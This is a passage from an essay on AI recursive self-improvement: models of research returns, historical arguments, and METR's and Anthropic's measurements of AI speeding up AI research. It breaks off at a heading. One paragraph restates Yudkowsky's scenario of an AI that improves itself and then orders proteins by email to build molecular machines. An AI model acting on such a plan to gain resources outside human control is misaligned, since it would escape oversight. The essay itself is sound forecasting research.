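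But the leading models also grew, and a researcher would learn little about the models of 2024 from an experiment that was large in 2016. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate, in which the input is the number of experiments a laboratory can run at close to the size of its best models. The cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages. This time they estimated *σ* at −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A *σ* of zero would mean that extra thought achieves nothing without extra experiments.

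Neither estimate deserves much weight. The headcounts include people who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and similar sources. Worst of all, Whitfill and Wu had no records of how much computing power went into research. They took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on computing for research as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every laboratory in every year. In the second estimate, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, although that number is one of the two inputs under study. Whitfill and Wu themselves say the result could be badly wrong.

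Tom Davidson of Forethought had earlier summarised the arguments on both sides, and economists have since treated the question as open. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists computing power for experiments among the possible bottlenecks and cites Whitfill and Wu, and later work by Whitfill and Epoch AI's Anson Ho. It adds that AI systems doing research also need chips to think, so a laboratory with a fixed supply may have to choose between more thinking and more experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* accepts that experiments could be the limit but leaves them out, so its conclusions hold only where experiments are not the limit. A laboratory could learn more by giving similar teams very different amounts of computing power for a few months and comparing what they discover.

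The worry applies mainly to AI on present chips. With abundant nanocomputers, the laboratory with the assembler would be more likely to run short of time for physical tests than of computing power for thought and experiments. Suppose its first superior mind thinks a thousand times faster than a person. If 10 per cent of research time stays the same, ten years of work takes about a year. If only 1 per cent does, it takes about 40 days. If waiting makes up 10 per cent but the assembler makes the waits a hundred times shorter, it takes about a week. Nobody has measured the share of time that would stay the same, so the sources support no particular speed-up for this step.

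## Whether each gain in intelligence makes the next one easier

Speeding up research helps less if the research keeps getting harder. If each improvement to a mind let it work ten times as fast, but the next improvement took ten times as much work, progress would not speed up. The step from a superior intelligence to a superintelligence therefore depends on whether the researchers' ability grows faster than the difficulty of the remaining problems.

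### Good's argument and its missing premise

I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, gave the argument its classic form in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual task. Designing machines is one of those tasks, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that people would never need to invent anything else.

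His premises show that the machine could design a better one, but not how much better or how soon. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10 per cent more intelligent, which then designs one 5 per cent more intelligent, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine would be more intelligent than its designer, but however long the series continued, none would be even 22 per cent more intelligent than the first.

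In 2010 David Chalmers supplied a premise that rules this out. His version of the argument goes from AI at the human level to AI somewhat beyond it, and then to AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The last step depends on the premise, which he called the proportionality thesis. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, quotes a later wording, in which an increase of *δ* in the intelligence of certain systems yields an increase of *δ* in the intelligence of the systems they can design. If each generation designs a successor that is 10 per cent more intelligent, the fiftieth successor is 117 times as intelligent as the first machine, assuming that intelligence can be meaningfully measured this way.

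But the thesis is about progress per generation, and a generation could be short or long. Fifty generations take about four years if each takes a month, and five centuries if each takes ten years. This is why Chalmers could defend an intelligence explosion and still predict it only "within centuries".

Bostrom brought time into the argument in his 2014 book with a ratio:

d*I*/d*t* = *O* / *D*

Here *I* is the system's intelligence, *O* is *optimisation power* (the skilled effort that goes into improving the system), and *D* is *recalcitrance* (the effort that each unit of improvement takes). Bostrom expected *O* to rise sharply once the system did most of the work of improving itself. If *O* grows in proportion to *I*, intelligence grows exponentially when *D* stays the same, faster than exponentially when *D* falls as *I* rises, and by the same amount each year when *D* rises in proportion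 to *I*.

The ratio explains little by itself, because any history of progress fits it for some value of *D*. It is still useful, because anyone who predicts an explosion has to say how they expect recalcitrance to change.

### Chain reactions

Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The reaction depends on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. While *k* was below 1, the number of neutrons rose a little and then levelled off each time Fermi pulled out a control rod. At *k* = 1.0006, it doubled every two minutes and would have kept doubling.

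The reactor's neutron level took about two minutes to double because a few of the neutrons came from later decays, and the reaction couldn't keep going without them. If *k* had been 1.0006 without the late neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times as fast. Whether a reaction grows therefore depends on *k*, but how fast it grows depends largely on the delay between generations. The same is true of self-improvement, although Yudkowsky said he meant the reactor as an illustration, not an argument.

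He described three possibilities for minds that invest their work in improving themselves:

- **Fizzle** (*k* below 1). Returns grow only with the logarithm of the work. An AI that puts in 1,000 units of work gets back 6.908 (using natural logarithms). If it reinvests these, it gets 6.915, and after that hardly anything changes.
- **Combustion** (*k* just above 1). AI gradually takes over more of the world's mental work, and the economy doubles in months instead of decades. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson.
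- **Explosion** (*k* well above 1, with short delays). One system rewrites its own software and acquires more hardware, without first having to build chip factories.

Yudkowsky cited human evolution as evidence of strong returns on improvements in intelligence. If intelligence became exponentially harder to improve, evolution should have taken far longer to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* than from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, but it did not take ten times as long. Humans later invented farming, science and computers but could never use them to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could make comparable changes to itself, so he expected its growth to be much faster than theirs.

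The fossil record is decent evidence against the idea that gains in intelligence fizzle out, at least for brains up to the human level. But Yudkowsky called his own summary of the record "incredibly oversimplified", and we can infer little from the record about how hard the next stage would be for engineers. The record also comes from the one lineage that produced observers, so it may make progress look easier than it usually is.

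### Easy improvements first

Hanson objects that researchers make the easy improvements first. By the time an AI is intelligent enough to do research, people have already made many of them, and the AI soon makes most of the rest.

A recent experiment shows the effect on a small scale. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that the agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars' worth of computing per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements at roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent of extra speed, so there were still improvements to find, but they were beyond these agents. A more capable agent might have kept going, so how easy an improvement is to find depends on the ability of whoever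 is looking. Hanson's point is right, but it doesn't settle whether the difficulty or the ability grows faster.

Max More also objected that human-level minds have existed in large numbers for a very long time and have not yet made human minds more intelligent. He saw no reason to expect an artificial mind of the same level to do so at once.

Yudkowsky's point about reinvestment is a good reply to More's objection. Developers can copy software, change one thing in the copy, test it and undo the change, which nobody can do with a person. They have also greatly improved neural networks without a theory of thought. But an upload's makers would have a full list of its synapses and might still have no idea which ones to change to make it wiser. The objection is therefore weak against trained AI, stronger against uploads and strongest against enhanced humans.

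### Two exponents

Economists can write the contest between ability and difficulty as an equation. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses one that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

(1/*A*) d*A*/d*t* = *θR*<sup>*λ*</sup>*A*<sup>−*β*</sup>

*A* is the level of software, or how much a given amount of computing power can achieve, and *R* is research effort. The left side is the growth rate of *A*, and *θ* is a constant. As before, the exponent *λ* measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. If it is 0.6, doubling effort speeds up progress by 52 per cent. The exponent *β* measures how fast discoveries get harder. If it is 0.5, the same effort produces 29 per cent less progress each time *A* doubles.

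With a fixed number of human researchers, progress slows whenever *β* is above 0. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, better software also means more research effort, so *R* = *cA* for some constant *c*. Substituting this gives

(1/*A*) d*A*/d*t* = *θc*<sup>*λ*</sup>*A*<sup>*λ*−*β*</sup>

Each time *A* doubles, its growth rate is multiplied by 2<sup>*λ*−*β*</sup>, and the next doubling takes 2<sup>*β*−*λ*</sup> times as long as the last. Progress accelerates if *λ* is greater than *β* and slows down if *λ* is smaller. In the table, the first doubling always takes six months.

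| *λ* | *β* | Time for the tenth doubling | Total for ten | Total for twenty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 9 hours | 12 months | 12 months |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 3.2 months | 45 months | 67 months |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 6 months | 60 months | 10 years |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 39 months | 182 months | 136 years |

The exponents in the top row are the ones built into Solomonoff's equations and Yudkowsky's 1996 series of halving waits. With these values, researchers never get in one another's way and discoveries never get harder, so an explosion in such a model is an assumption rather than a result. Sceptics can make the same mistake in reverse. Anyone who has capability grow with the logarithm of effort, as in Vinge's "Murphy's Counterpoint", assumes the levelling-off from the start.

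People often make this choice without writing an equation. "Each machine designs a better one" suggests a *β* close to 0, and "the easy discoveries are gone" suggests a *β* greater than *λ*. In the lower three rows, *β* ranges only from 0.5 to 0.9, but the time for twenty doublings ranges from under six years to more than a century.

An exponent that fits past growth can also stop fitting. The human population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and 40 years to double from 3.2 billion. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted population figures like these to an accelerating curve that reached infinity on 13 November 2026. Population growth began to slow within a decade, and the world now has a little over eight billion people.

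Whether improvements get harder also depends on whether they are measured as percentages or as fixed amounts. With *β* at 0.5, each further 1 per cent increase in *A* takes more effort than the last, but each further increase of a fixed size takes less.

### What ten doublings would achieve

Ten doublings make software 1,024 times as efficient. Developers could then run 1,024 copies of a mind on the computers that used to run one, which would give them more workers but not a different kind of mind. Or they could train a new system as if they had 1,024 times the computing power.

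Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate that this combined measure, *effective compute*, has recently grown about tenfold a year. At that rate, ten doublings equal about three years of ordinary progress, which they compare with the time from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that ten doublings would add about 45 points on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one scale. That is nearly three times the 16 points by which Claude Opus 4.8 outscores Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

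That would be a great deal of progress, but nobody knows what score a superintelligence would get. Davidson and Houlden cite a guess by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a millionfold gain in effective compute, or twenty doublings, might allow a thousand times as many copies of an AI, each thinking four times as fast and much more capable. On their reading, such an AI would outperform the best human researcher by about three times as much as the best human outperforms a typical expert.

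Even this might be superintelligence in AI research only. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter elsewhere. A program can check whether new code runs faster, so AI can practise that skill easily. Judgement in medicine or politics is much harder to check. Narrow capabilities could therefore accelerate, with each gain helping to produce the next, while broad ones lag. The result would not be superintelligence as defined here, which requires excelling in practically every field.

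### Measuring the returns

Researchers can't observe *λ* and *β* directly, but they can estimate their ratio, *r* = *λ*/*β*. When progress is steady, difficulty rises just fast enough to cancel the growth in effort, so *r* equals the growth rate of the technology, *A*, divided by the growth rate of research effort, *R*. This means the technology doubles *r* times each time research effort doubles. If AI does the research, progress accelerates when *r* is above 1.

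| Field | Estimate of *r* | Measure of research effort |
|---|---|---|
| US economy as a whole | 0.32, or 0.25 in Epoch AI's replication | Research spending, adjusted for wages |
| Stockfish, a chess program | 0.83 | Tests of proposed changes |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | Authors of relevant papers |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | Authors of relevant papers |
| SAT solvers | 3.5 | Authors of relevant papers |
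| Computer chips | About 5 | All research inputs |

The first estimate comes from a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that ideas are getting harder to find in field after field. Returns to research can still be high when this happens, so the finding doesn't prove that self-improvement would fizzle out, as people often assume. In the chip industry, by their count, doubling the density of a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. That is about four doublings of research effort over a period in which density doubled more than twenty times, so *r* is about 5.

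The best software data come from the chess program Stockfish, because its developers record every test and measure how much each change improves play. Epoch AI gives its Stockfish estimate a standard error of 0.15, so values from about 0.5 to 1.1 are reasonable. Epoch had only one average growth rate for each of the other software fields, and none of the estimates above 1 is statistically significant. Improving a chess program is also a much smaller task than improving a general AI system.

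Davidson and Houlden started from the figure for image recognition and adjusted it to describe AI systems that do all the research on a fixed stock of computers:

| Adjustment | *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting value | 1.4 |
| Better training makes systems more capable as well as cheaper | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve systems after the main training | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments no longer grows | 3 |
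| Researchers get no larger machines for which to invent new algorithms | 1.7 |
| Returns fall further by 2030 | 1.2 |

Their range is 0.4 to 3.6. Each adjustment is sensible but rests partly on judgement, and together they determine the answer. Without the two increases, the same reductions would leave about 0.4. In an earlier review for Forethought, Eth and Davidson considered 0.5 to 2 a reasonable range. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that such estimates rest on weak data and badly specified models, and that targeted experiments would do more to settle the question. That seems right, since statistics on human research can't show how AI researchers would behave.

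Over a short run of progress, *r* may matter less than the debate suggests, because progress that gradually slows can still go far if it starts fast enough. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months, where a doubling is any improvement as useful as having twice as many copies of the AI. They also assume that fully automating research would immediately make progress eight times as fast, so the first doubling would take 11 days. With their middle value for how well parallel effort adds up, ten doublings would take 3.2 months if *r* stayed at 1.2, and 4.8 months if it stayed at 0.8 and progress slowed. If the initial speed-up were twofold instead of eightfold, both times would be four times as long.

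### The 15 per cent test

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could already sustain its own acceleration without more people or more computing power. In their model, this happens if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

1. *The returns to research.* They assume that both algorithmic efficiency and research effort triple every year, which makes this number 1.
2. *The extra research effort that comes from a more capable AI.* They call this the hardest of the three to measure.
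3. *The extra capability that comes from better algorithms.* This is about 6.5 when they measure capability with Epoch AI's index.

The second number therefore has to be greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to raise research productivity by more than about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have to make a laboratory's research that much more productive.

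Engineers at Anthropic have reported that their company's AI model, Claude, makes them about four times as productive. Spread over the 16 points since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that is a gain of 9 per cent a point. To pass the test, they would have needed a gain of more than ninefold over the same points. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, and conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough but is getting stronger.

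This conclusion is uncertain because it depends heavily on the first number, the estimate that software efficiency grows threefold a year. Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold, which would raise the returns to research to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, so the reported 9 per cent would be enough. In a note for METR (2026), two of the nine authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration. The test is more useful than its first result because laboratories could repeat it with better data for every new model.

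### Three feedback loops

AI can also improve the hardware it runs on. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, describe three loops and give rough chances that each would accelerate by itself if people did nothing to slow it:

| Loop | How it works | *r* | Chance of acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI writes better AI software | Around 1 | 50% |
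| Chip technology | AI designs better chips | Comfortably above 1 | 65% |
| Chip production | AI and robots build more chips | Above 1 | 80% |

They add the values of *r* when several loops run together, so the chance rises to about 75 per cent for the first two and 90 per cent for all three. But the loops are not independent, because all three weaken if extra intelligence turns out to be of little help in research.

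The most reliable loop is also the slowest at present. Software can change in hours, but a new chip takes months to manufacture, and a new chip factory takes years to build. These waits slow the growth a great deal without stopping it, as delayed neutrons did in Fermi's reactor.

An assembler would shorten both hardware loops. In chip technology, the laboratory could build a new nanocomputer design directly from a list of instructions and test it the same day, whereas a chipmaker has to prepare a factory first. In production, assemblers would replace the factories and, by either Forethought's estimate or Drexler's, would multiply much faster than factories do.

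Copying alone doesn't make growth accelerate. Twice as many assemblers build twice as many new ones, so the doubling time stays the same until someone improves the design. An assembler mainly changes the delay, which matters more in production than a small change in *r*. Ten doublings take ten years at one a year, but ten weeks at one a week.

Rapid growth in computing power could also strengthen the software loop. Davidson and Houlden made two cuts to their estimate of *r*, from 4 to 1.7, because they assumed that computing power would stop growing. Those cuts would not apply in a laboratory whose computers multiply every few weeks, and the same method would give about 2.8 instead of 1.2. The higher value would last only until the laboratory ran short of energy, cooling or materials. Epoch AI gives some support to the idea that better hardware speeds up software progress. It notes that the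 two have historically improved at similar rates, perhaps because better computers let researchers try more complicated algorithms.

Yudkowsky's explosion scenario includes the same hardware loops, but the AI comes before the nanotechnology. The AI first improves its own software as far as it can. It then works out how to design proteins, orders them by email from laboratories that deliver within 72 hours, and uses them to build molecular machines and faster processors. Nanotechnology here speeds up an explosion that has already begun, so the scenario would support the general claim but not the nanotechnology argument.

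### How far there is to go

Even if *r* starts well above 1, it must eventually fall, because no software can run a human-level mind on a pocket calculator. Accelerating progress therefore follows an S-shaped curve, and the question is whether it reaches superintelligence before the curve flattens.

Davidson and Houlden estimate in two parts how much more efficient AI learning could become. They first compare AI training with human learning. They suppose that training the first AI able to take over AI research will need 10<sup>28</sup> operations. A human brain performs about 10<sup>24</sup> in thirty years of learning, at Carlsmith's middle estimate, so training would be about four factors of ten less efficient. They allow for a range of two to six factors. They then estimate how much better than a human a learner could be. People see little data for the size of their brains, spend much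 of their time on irrelevant things, and can share what they know only through language. Davidson and Houlden give a range for the gain from removing each of these and several other handicaps. The product is between 4 and 14 factors of ten, but they lower the top to 10 in case they have counted some gains twice.

The total is 6 to 16 factors of ten, or 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate. They admit that much of this is guesswork. By comparison, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to match GPT-2 fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, which is less than three factors of ten. If the true limit is near 6 factors of ten, software would stop improving at about the level where Greenblatt guesses an AI researcher would be superintelligent. If it is 16, the limit would hardly matter. Nanocomputers would allow further progress in either case, because the limit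 applies to what software can do on a given amount of hardware.

Some limits are much closer. If the chips in a data centre already do half the useful work they theoretically could, better low-level code can at most double their output. Progress can also stall when AI improves only one part of a process. If a training run uses half its computation on each of two stages, and AI makes one stage a million times as efficient, the whole run becomes only about twice as efficient. Amdahl's law limits a fast mind with slow experiments for the same reason. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls until the neglected part catches up.

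These estimates help show how long the third wait, from the first superior intelligence to superintelligence, might be for the laboratory with the assembler. Davidson and Houlden give about a 60 per cent chance that fully automated research would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would fit in more than ten. They put a superintelligent AI researcher roughly six years of progress away, so the chance of reaching it within the first year would be between 20 and 60 per cent. Those odds assume that the first superior intelligence can replace every researcher with 30 copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. They also assume that computing power stays fixed, whereas the assembler would give the laboratory more. A wait of about a year for superintelligence in AI research is therefore plausible. The sources don't support any figure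 for superintelligence in every field, and none of their estimates of returns supports a wait of days.

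## What has been measured as AI systems reached and passed human performance

Training AI systems is the only route to a superior intelligence that has gone far enough to test, against a record, the general claim that any such route would quickly lead to superintelligence. If the claim is right, systems that pass the human level at some skill should soon be far beyond it, and AI progress should speed up as AI takes over the research.

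### Single skills

AI Impacts (2020), a group that studies the future of AI, worked out how long programs took to cross the range of human ability in several skills. The table combines its summary for image classification with three histories of games: *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* and *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, a video game about war.

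| Skill | From beginner to the top of the human range | From there to the best program of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | About 49 years | About 11 years |
| Go | More than 30 years | 3 years |
| StarCraft | About 21 years, to high professional level | About 2 years |
| Classifying photographs (ImageNet) | 3 years, from an untrained to a trained person | No figure |

The histories end in 2020, so the last column mostly shows how recently programs had passed the best humans. It is therefore weak support for the general claim, even though in each game programs spent less time above the human range than inside it.

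Chess programs overtook the best humans gradually. Players have *Elo ratings*, which go up when they win and down when they lose. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as much as the opponent. AI Impacts puts beginners at about 800 and the highest rating any human has reached at 2882. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, a forum post, follows the top program on a Swedish rating list. The top program was rated 1631 in 1984, and by 2005 its successor at the top of the list had passed the best humans. Ratings rose by roughly 60 points a year, enough for each year's program to score about 59 per cent against the previous year's.

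IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. This suggests that a great deal of extra hardware put it about eight years ahead of ordinary machines.

Progress in Go looks more like an explosion. Go programs improved slowly for decades, and then DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. According to Vazquez Nunez, Lee was commonly considered the strongest player in the world at the time. Some of the jump came from hardware. According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, the programs at one event in November 2014 ran on two-core laptops, while AlphaGo used 1,202 processors in a match in October 2015.

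In 2017 DeepMind reported that a new version, AlphaGo Zero, had learned Go without studying any human play. It started with random moves and trained by playing against itself. After three days it beat the version that had beaten Lee by 100 games to none. This figure of three days is easy to misuse in arguments about speed, because it covers only one training run. People had needed more than thirty years to work out how to write a program that could learn so well in that time.

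These records do show that human ability is not a natural limit, since programs passed it and kept improving. They also show how wide a range the "human level" can cover. A chess program that gains 60 rating points a year takes about 35 years to get from a beginner's rating to the human record, but only 18 if it starts from 1800, the rating that Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, gives for a strong club player. An AI might similarly take years to get from an average researcher's level to the best researcher's, or it might start close to the top.

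Game results are much weaker evidence about general intelligence. A chess program that wins more games doesn't get any better at writing chess programs, so people had to make the improvements throughout. Self-play is closer to self-improvement, because a stronger player gives itself stronger games to learn from. But it works because the rules of Go determine the winner immediately and with little computation, and there is no comparable rule for judging research ideas. Skill at a game also doesn't help with other work, even for a program as strong as the chess app on Stafford's phone, which plays at grandmaster level.

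### Scores across many tests

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index measures a much wider range of abilities than any single game does. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the index grew 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than in the two years before. Growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete, as measured by METR, sped up by 40 per cent in October 2024.

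So broad progress has accelerated at least once, but AI systems doing AI research can't have had much to do with it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude still wrote only a low single-digit percentage of the company's new code at the start of 2025. Epoch AI points out that the acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning. People had found a better way to train AI, and until someone has ruled out causes like this one, an acceleration is not evidence of a feedback loop.

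A change of pace on the index also takes a while to detect. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 in November 2025, with an uncertainty range of 151.5 to 158.4. The best score has been rising by about 15 points a year, so that range covers more than five months of progress. Epoch AI changed the statistical model behind the index in November 2026 to get better estimates of uncertainty, according to its *Our latest work*.

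A high score doesn't mean a system can do a job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although two were the highest-scoring models on Epoch's index.

### The length of task an AI can complete

METR's measure is closer to ordinary work. It gives people and AI models the same tasks and records how long the people take. A model's *50 per cent time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put this at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out nine months later. (In March it corrected its method, which cut the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent.)

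By spring 2026, METR had found that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, and had said that this was near the top of what it could measure without new tasks. Going from 16 hours to 512, about three months of full-time work, takes five doublings. METR's estimates of the doubling time have ranged from about seven months, for the early years of the series, to about three months since 2024.

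| Doubling time | Wait for five doublings | Date, counting from April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 15 months | July 2027 |
| 4 months | 20 months | December 2027 |
| 7 months | 35 months | March 2029 |

In the feedback argument, acceleration would mean that the doubling time keeps shrinking. A constant doubling time is exponential growth, which is fast but not what Solomonoff's or Yudkowsky's calculations predict.

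Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's measurements in November with much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two tasks, and staff at a single organisation judged the designs. But choosing what to investigate is a large part of research, and it is more like designing a test than fixing a program.

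The technology writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the time horizon exaggerates what AI can do in practice. He compared it with data from OpenAI and Google about how their own staff use AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of the real tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly than expected from extrapolations of METR's trend. He thinks the tests exaggerate because a program has to be able to mark the answers, which makes the tasks tidier than real work.

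Four months at one company is a short record, and Anthropic has not published comparable data. Staff who trust a system more will also probably give it harder jobs, so its success rate would understate its progress. Even so, Naam's comparison is a good reason not to assume that a system with a 16-hour horizon can take over any 16-hour job.

### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026. In September the company published a broader measure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, using a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

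Anthropic had its own models rate Slack messages and other records of its work. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26 per cent of the AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It did none of the measured work at AL5. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that companies have no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks.

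Figures like these measure the share of work that is automated, not the rate of progress, though people often confuse the two. The share can change a great deal without the rate changing.

- If AI takes over 80 of the lines, its share is 80 per cent and the team's output is the same as before.
- If the people keep writing their 100 lines and AI adds another 400, its share is again 80 per cent, but the output is five times as large.
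- If hardly any of those 400 lines were worth writing, the research may not speed up at all.

A writer at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, expected something like the third case. He guessed that engineers whose AI wrote 90 per cent of their code would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value. Other parts of the work can also slow engineers down. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that review became the bottleneck at Anthropic because people could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it.

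The share of research done by AI can't go above 100 per cent either, so once AI did all of it, the share would stay the same whether progress sped up or slowed down. To show acceleration, a laboratory would have to complete similar projects in less time, or improve its models by more each year.

OpenAI's announcement of September 2026 has the same limitation, in that it describes what a system can do rather than how much faster OpenAI's research now goes. In *Research acceleration*, the company said that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it meant a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

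Outside tests also suggest that AI agents' engineering is ahead of their judgement. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases are too few for a reliable measurement, so the result is better treated as a warning.

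Progress has been rapid on research tasks with a clear score. PostTrainBench tests how much an AI agent can improve another model by training it further. The best score was 9.9 per cent in September 2025 and 23.2 per cent when the benchmark came out in March 2026. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 468* that an agent called Locus had reached 44.7 per cent by August. Locus ran on Claude Opus 5, which scored 34.1 per cent without it, so the software around the model added about 11 percentage points.

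### Whether AI research has become faster

METR came closest to measuring the rate of progress when its staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use Anthropic's models for free in the analysis.

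The main evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes from Anthropic's own version of the Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. A faster rise after that date would mean that progress had sped up.

| Estimate | Speed-up | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's report on its Haiku 5.5 model | 1.7 | Fewer unreleased models than METR used |
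| METR's main estimate | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | Anthropic's index, with unreleased models |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 | Different choices of method |
| METR's estimate with other developers included | 1.4 | Models from all developers |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (1.3 to 3) | All the evidence, including what the public can't see |
| Anthropic's staff | 12 | Informal polls about their own productivity |

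METR's main estimate is that Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it previously made in about two. METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power did not cause this speedup. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing has grown about fourfold a year since 2023, but steady growth like this can only sustain progress, not explain why it sped up.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but calls this figure very uncertain too. If progress doubled in speed and AI supplied four-fifths of the increase, progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. This is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI research, but the speed-up is much smaller than the eightfold one that Davidson and Houlden assumed for fully automated research.

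The size of the effect depends on which models are compared and where the change of pace begins. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a blog post about Claude Mythos Preview, gives an extreme example from Anthropic's earlier figures. Progress speeds up 1.86-fold if the faster period starts at Claude Opus 4.5, but 4.28-fold if it starts at the next model, Opus 4.6, because a single jump of about eight points in two months dominates the result. That jump may have come largely from Mythos Preview being a bigger model, in which case progress could slow down again.

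METR's longer record is also vulnerable to this, but less so. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes the acceleration very seriously but concedes that someone who saw only the released models could argue for one jump at Mythos and no other change. The unreleased models make that reading hard to defend. He also notes that Anthropic's report on Opus 5.5, six weeks earlier, had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5.

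When METR included other developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests. The index also consists of tasks that are easy to check, the kind on which AI improves fastest.

Outsiders can't settle these questions because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that publishing what drives the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap for going faster. That is a reasonable concern, but without the evidence readers have to trust METR's judgement.

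An example from August shows how much wording can matter. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version of the same report, it gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

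### Twelve times as productive, twice as fast

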